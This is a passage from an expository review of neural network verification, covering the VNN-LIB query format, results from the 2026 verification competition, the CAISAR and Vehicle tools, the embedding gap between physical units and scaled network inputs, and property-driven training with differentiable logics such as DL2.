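Roy and colleagues also give each query an exact mathematical meaning, and they wrote the whole definition in Agda, a proof checker, to make sure it is consistent. But the meaning of a query depends on the meaning of the network file, which is usually in the ONNX format. The ONNX documentation, as quoted by Cordeiro and colleagues, says only that convolution, a standard operation in image networks, "consumes an input tensor and a filter, and computes the output".

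Version 2.0 deals with this by listing what an exact description of a network format must provide and building on that list. This division of labour is sensible, but someone still has to write the description. A working group began writing one for part of ONNX in 2024 but had not announced a release date by 2026.

### The 2026 competition

Adoption was quick. According to Ladner and colleagues, all 24 benchmarks in the main track came in both versions, and four of the six in the secondary track came only in version 2.0. The tools could read most of the version 2.0 files and fell back on version 1.0 when a file used features they did not support. SobolBox, which searches for counterexamples by sampling, accepted only version 1.0. A new tool called Agate could not yet read strict inequalities such as the one in line 13.

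On the ACAS Xu monotonicity benchmark, four tools found counterexamples for all 50 questions, and a fifth found them for 47. This shows that verifiers can read and refute such queries, but not that they can prove monotonicity for networks of this size, because all 50 properties were false. The organisers have not yet published a description of the benchmark, so it is unclear whether anyone thinks these networks should be monotone. The benchmark that compares pairs of ACAS Xu networks was a better test of whether verifiers can prove properties. The winner, α,β-CROWN, proved 46 of the 50 properties and refuted the other four.

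A benchmark on cruise control shows why number types matter. On its 50 questions, α,β-CROWN reported 34 proofs and 16 counterexamples, while Vibecheck and PyRAT, the tools in second and third place, each reported 17 counterexamples. Vibecheck and PyRAT must therefore each have reported a counterexample to something α,β-CROWN had proved, yet none of the three tools lost points. This is probably because, under the 2026 rules, a counterexample that misses by at most 0.0001 earns full points without overturning another tool's proof.

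### Stating a property once

VNN-LIB is a language for verifiers, and people would rather write something shorter. *Vehicle* and CAISAR are two systems that let them do so.

CAISAR builds on Why3, an established platform for verifying ordinary programs. A user can specify in a few lines that a network should be robust around every example in a data file, and CAISAR generates the separate verification queries. It can send them to nine verification tools, including α,β-CROWN and Marabou.

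When a tool can't read part of a property, CAISAR moves that part into the network. For the monotonicity of g, it could build a network that takes x1, x2 and an increase t and returns g(x1 + t, x2) − g(x1, x2). The tool then only has to verify that this single output is never negative, which even version 1.0 can express. This is the same two-copy query as before, except that CAISAR merges the copies automatically.

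The translation can make verification much slower. *The CAISAR Platform* reports a test on support vector machines, an older kind of classifier that CAISAR converts into a network. PyRAT gave the same answers as a specialised tool on ten robustness questions, but took about 20 seconds per question, compared with about 0.05 seconds for the specialised tool. When the property was that two networks give nearly equal outputs, every verifier ran out of time.

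Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2024) built *Vehicle* to cover more of the process with a single statement of the property. It translates that statement into a training objective, queries for a verifier, and a form that a proof assistant can use in a proof about the whole system. But Cordeiro and colleagues note that *Vehicle* connects to far fewer verifiers than CAISAR does.

### The embedding gap

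Daggitt and colleagues explain the need for such a system with a car that has to stay on a straight road, 6 metres wide, in a crosswind. A network receives the current sensor reading s and the previous one p, both in metres from the centre, and returns a change f in the car's sideways speed. They proved that the car never leaves the road if the wind changes by at most 1 per time step, the sensor is off by at most 0.25, and the network meets one condition:

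|f + 2s − p| < 1.25 whenever s and p are both between −3.25 and 3.25

The expression 2s − p equals s + (s − p), which is the car's next position if it kept drifting at the same rate. So the network has to cancel most of the drift.

The software converts each reading of x metres to (x + 4)/8 before passing it to the network, so the centre of the road becomes 0.5 and the range from −3.25 to 3.25 becomes 0.09375 to 0.90625. Daggitt and colleagues use the term "embedding gap" for the difficulty of connecting a property stated in metres to one stated in the numbers the network uses.

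Suppose a developer converts the range correctly but forgets to convert s and p in the condition. With the converted readings, 2s − p lies between −0.71875 and 1.71875. A network that always returns −0.5 then keeps the sum between −1.21875 and 1.21875, so a verifier correctly proves the condition. In metres, the condition fails when both readings are 3, because the sum is −0.5 + 6 − 3 = 2.5. A car controlled by this network that starts in the middle of the road, with no wind and no sideways speed, is off the road by the fifth time step.

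In *Vehicle*, the user writes the condition in metres and the conversion as a separate function, and the program generates the query for the verifier from them. This prevents that particular mistake, but someone still has to make sure that the deployed software uses the same conversion.

Scaling affects some properties more than others. A robustness radius of 0.1 on the scaled readings corresponds to 0.8 metres on the road. Scaling does not change the direction of a monotonicity requirement, but the developer still has to convert the input range.

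Categorical inputs cause a different kind of gap. If a form codes "no" as 0 and "yes" as 1, the usual query also allows any value in between. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that a counterexample with the value 0.97 then corresponds to no possible answer. The specification can restrict the input to 0 or 1, but each such restriction adds cases for the verifier to check.

Including the conversion in the question makes the property easier to read and safer to write, but in one test the tools were less reliable at checking it. *The CAISAR Platform* describes a test of the ten ACAS Xu properties, first with inputs that people had already scaled and then in feet and radians, with the scaling built into the network. PyRAT settled six in the first form but only two in the second before time ran out. The Python version of Marabou reported counterexamples to three properties that are known to hold.

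### Turning a property into a loss

Property-driven training adds a chosen property to what training minimises. Flinkow and colleagues use

loss = λ · (prediction error) + (1 − λ) · (worst violation found)

where λ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance. To calculate the second part, they need a number for how badly the network violates a logical statement. A differentiable logic is a set of rules for translating statements into such numbers. In a logic called DL2, the rule for "t is at most u" is

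max(0, t − u)

The result is 0 if the statement is true, and otherwise the amount by which t exceeds u. For example, suppose the requirement is that g must not fall as x1 rises from 0 with x2 fixed at 0.6. At x1 = 0, g is 0.1. At x1 = 0.3, g is −0.2, so the violation is 0.1 − (−0.2) = 0.3. A search that follows the slope continues to x1 = 0.6, where g is −0.5 and the violation reaches its maximum of 0.6. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce this violation.

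Since 0 means "true", DL2 can translate "and" as a sum, which is 0 only if both parts are, and "or" as a product, which is 0 if either part is. Other logics use different rules, and Flinkow and colleagues cite proofs that no differentiable logic can have every desirable feature.

The search works like the attacks in adversarial training, but the region can be any box, and the postcondition need not concern a class. This makes the method more general, but it proves nothing, because the search may miss the worst violation. Certified training for robustness avoids that weakness by using guaranteed bounds, and Flinkow and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches.

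### What the training achieved

Flinkow and colleagues first trained an MNIST digit classifier for standard robustness, requiring its outputs to change by at most 0.05 for input changes within a radius of 0.3. With ordinary training, the network met this requirement for 86% of random changes but only 0.5% of changes chosen by an attack. With DL2, it withstood the attack in 92% of cases, but its accuracy fell from 99.3% to 97.0%. A fuzzy logic, which grades truth between 0 and 1, did equally well against the attack, but accuracy fell to 86.3%. The choice of logic can therefore greatly affect accuracy. Tramèr and colleagues could also change which digit some images show at this radius.

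The second experiment used a small network that steers a gliding drone along a sloping line by shifting the drone's centre of mass. The network's output ranges from 0.181 to 0.193. The table shows how often each requirement held under attack, with the results for DL2 in the last two columns. The prediction error with ordinary training was 0.00036.

| Requirement | Ordinary training | DL2 | Prediction error, DL2 |
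|---|---|---|---|
| Far above the line: pitch down | 34% | 98% | 0.00066 |
| Near the line at a suitable angle: output between 0.184 and 0.19 | 0% | 95% | 0.00104 |
| Just above the line, fast and pitching down quickly: pitch up | 0% | 95% | 0.00123 |
| Near the line: output changes by at most 0.3 times the input | 0% | 72% | 0.00185 |

A fuzzy logic did better on the last requirement, at 94%, but its error was 0.00217, or about 18% of the output's whole range, compared with 3% for ordinary training.

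These are large improvements, though probably measured on few test cases, since every percentage in the original results is a multiple of 1/64. The third requirement is the most puzzling, because the ordinary network fitted the data closely but violated this requirement on every random sample as well as under attack. The data and the requirement probably conflict over what the drone should do, and training can't determine which is right.

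### Training for one property and verifying another

Cordeiro and colleagues warn that researchers often train for one property and verify a different one, even in simple cases of robustness. For example, Casadio and colleagues trained a traffic-sign network for Lipschitz robustness, and it usually satisfied standard robustness but rarely classification robustness. Someone who calls all three properties "robustness" could easily train a network for one and then find that it fails verification for another.

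The mismatch is subtler for the drone, whose height limits in the original requirements depend on its horizontal position because the line slopes. The training method accepts only boxes with fixed sides, so it can't represent that region exactly. Either training would miss inputs that a verifier given the original requirement would check, or it would include inputs that don't matter.

*Vehicle* aims to generate both the loss and the verifier's query from one statement, which would prevent the first kind of mismatch. A loss of zero would still be weaker than a proof, because it covers only the inputs that the search tried. No existing system provides everything Cordeiro and colleagues want, which also includes checkable proofs and guarantees about the deployed code.

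### Whether a common template is enough

The monotonicity query for g is a template. A bank can reuse it for a credit model by changing the number of inputs, specifying which inputs the monotonicity applies to and in which direction, and filling in the valid ranges. A template for local robustness needs examples, a distance and a radius. It is debatable whether requirements with so many blanks count as shared.

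Filling in the blanks takes little work compared with the work these properties save. A loan officer can say whether the output should rise or fall as an input increases without knowing anything about neural networks, and the verifier, the two-copy construction and the translation into a loss stay the same. Reachability is a precedent in software verification, where someone has to mark the error in each program but every tool checks whether the program can reach it.

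The objection is that the result can depend on how the blanks are filled in. Suppose the valid range of x2 in g is 0 to 0.25 instead of 0 to 1. The second ReLU is then active only when x1 is above 0.25, and there the first ReLU is active too, so the slope in x1 is never negative. Changing one number in line 9 of the query therefore changes the result from a counterexample to a proof, and both results are correct. Two banks could each announce that their model is "verified monotone" and mean quite different things. Freedom from data races, by contrast, has no such blanks to fill in. The problem is worse for images, because nobody can define the valid inputs exactly.

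The objection holds for verification results, so a claim that a network has been verified means little unless the developer publishes the completed template. It is a weaker argument against building common tools, which need only the form of the property. Some blanks in the template are also riskier to fill in than others. A proof of monotonicity over a wide range covers every narrower range within it, so a bank that is unsure which range to use can choose a wide one. At worst, the result is a counterexample involving an applicant who could not exist. Choosing a large robustness radius is riskier, because it may require the network to ignore a real difference between two digits.
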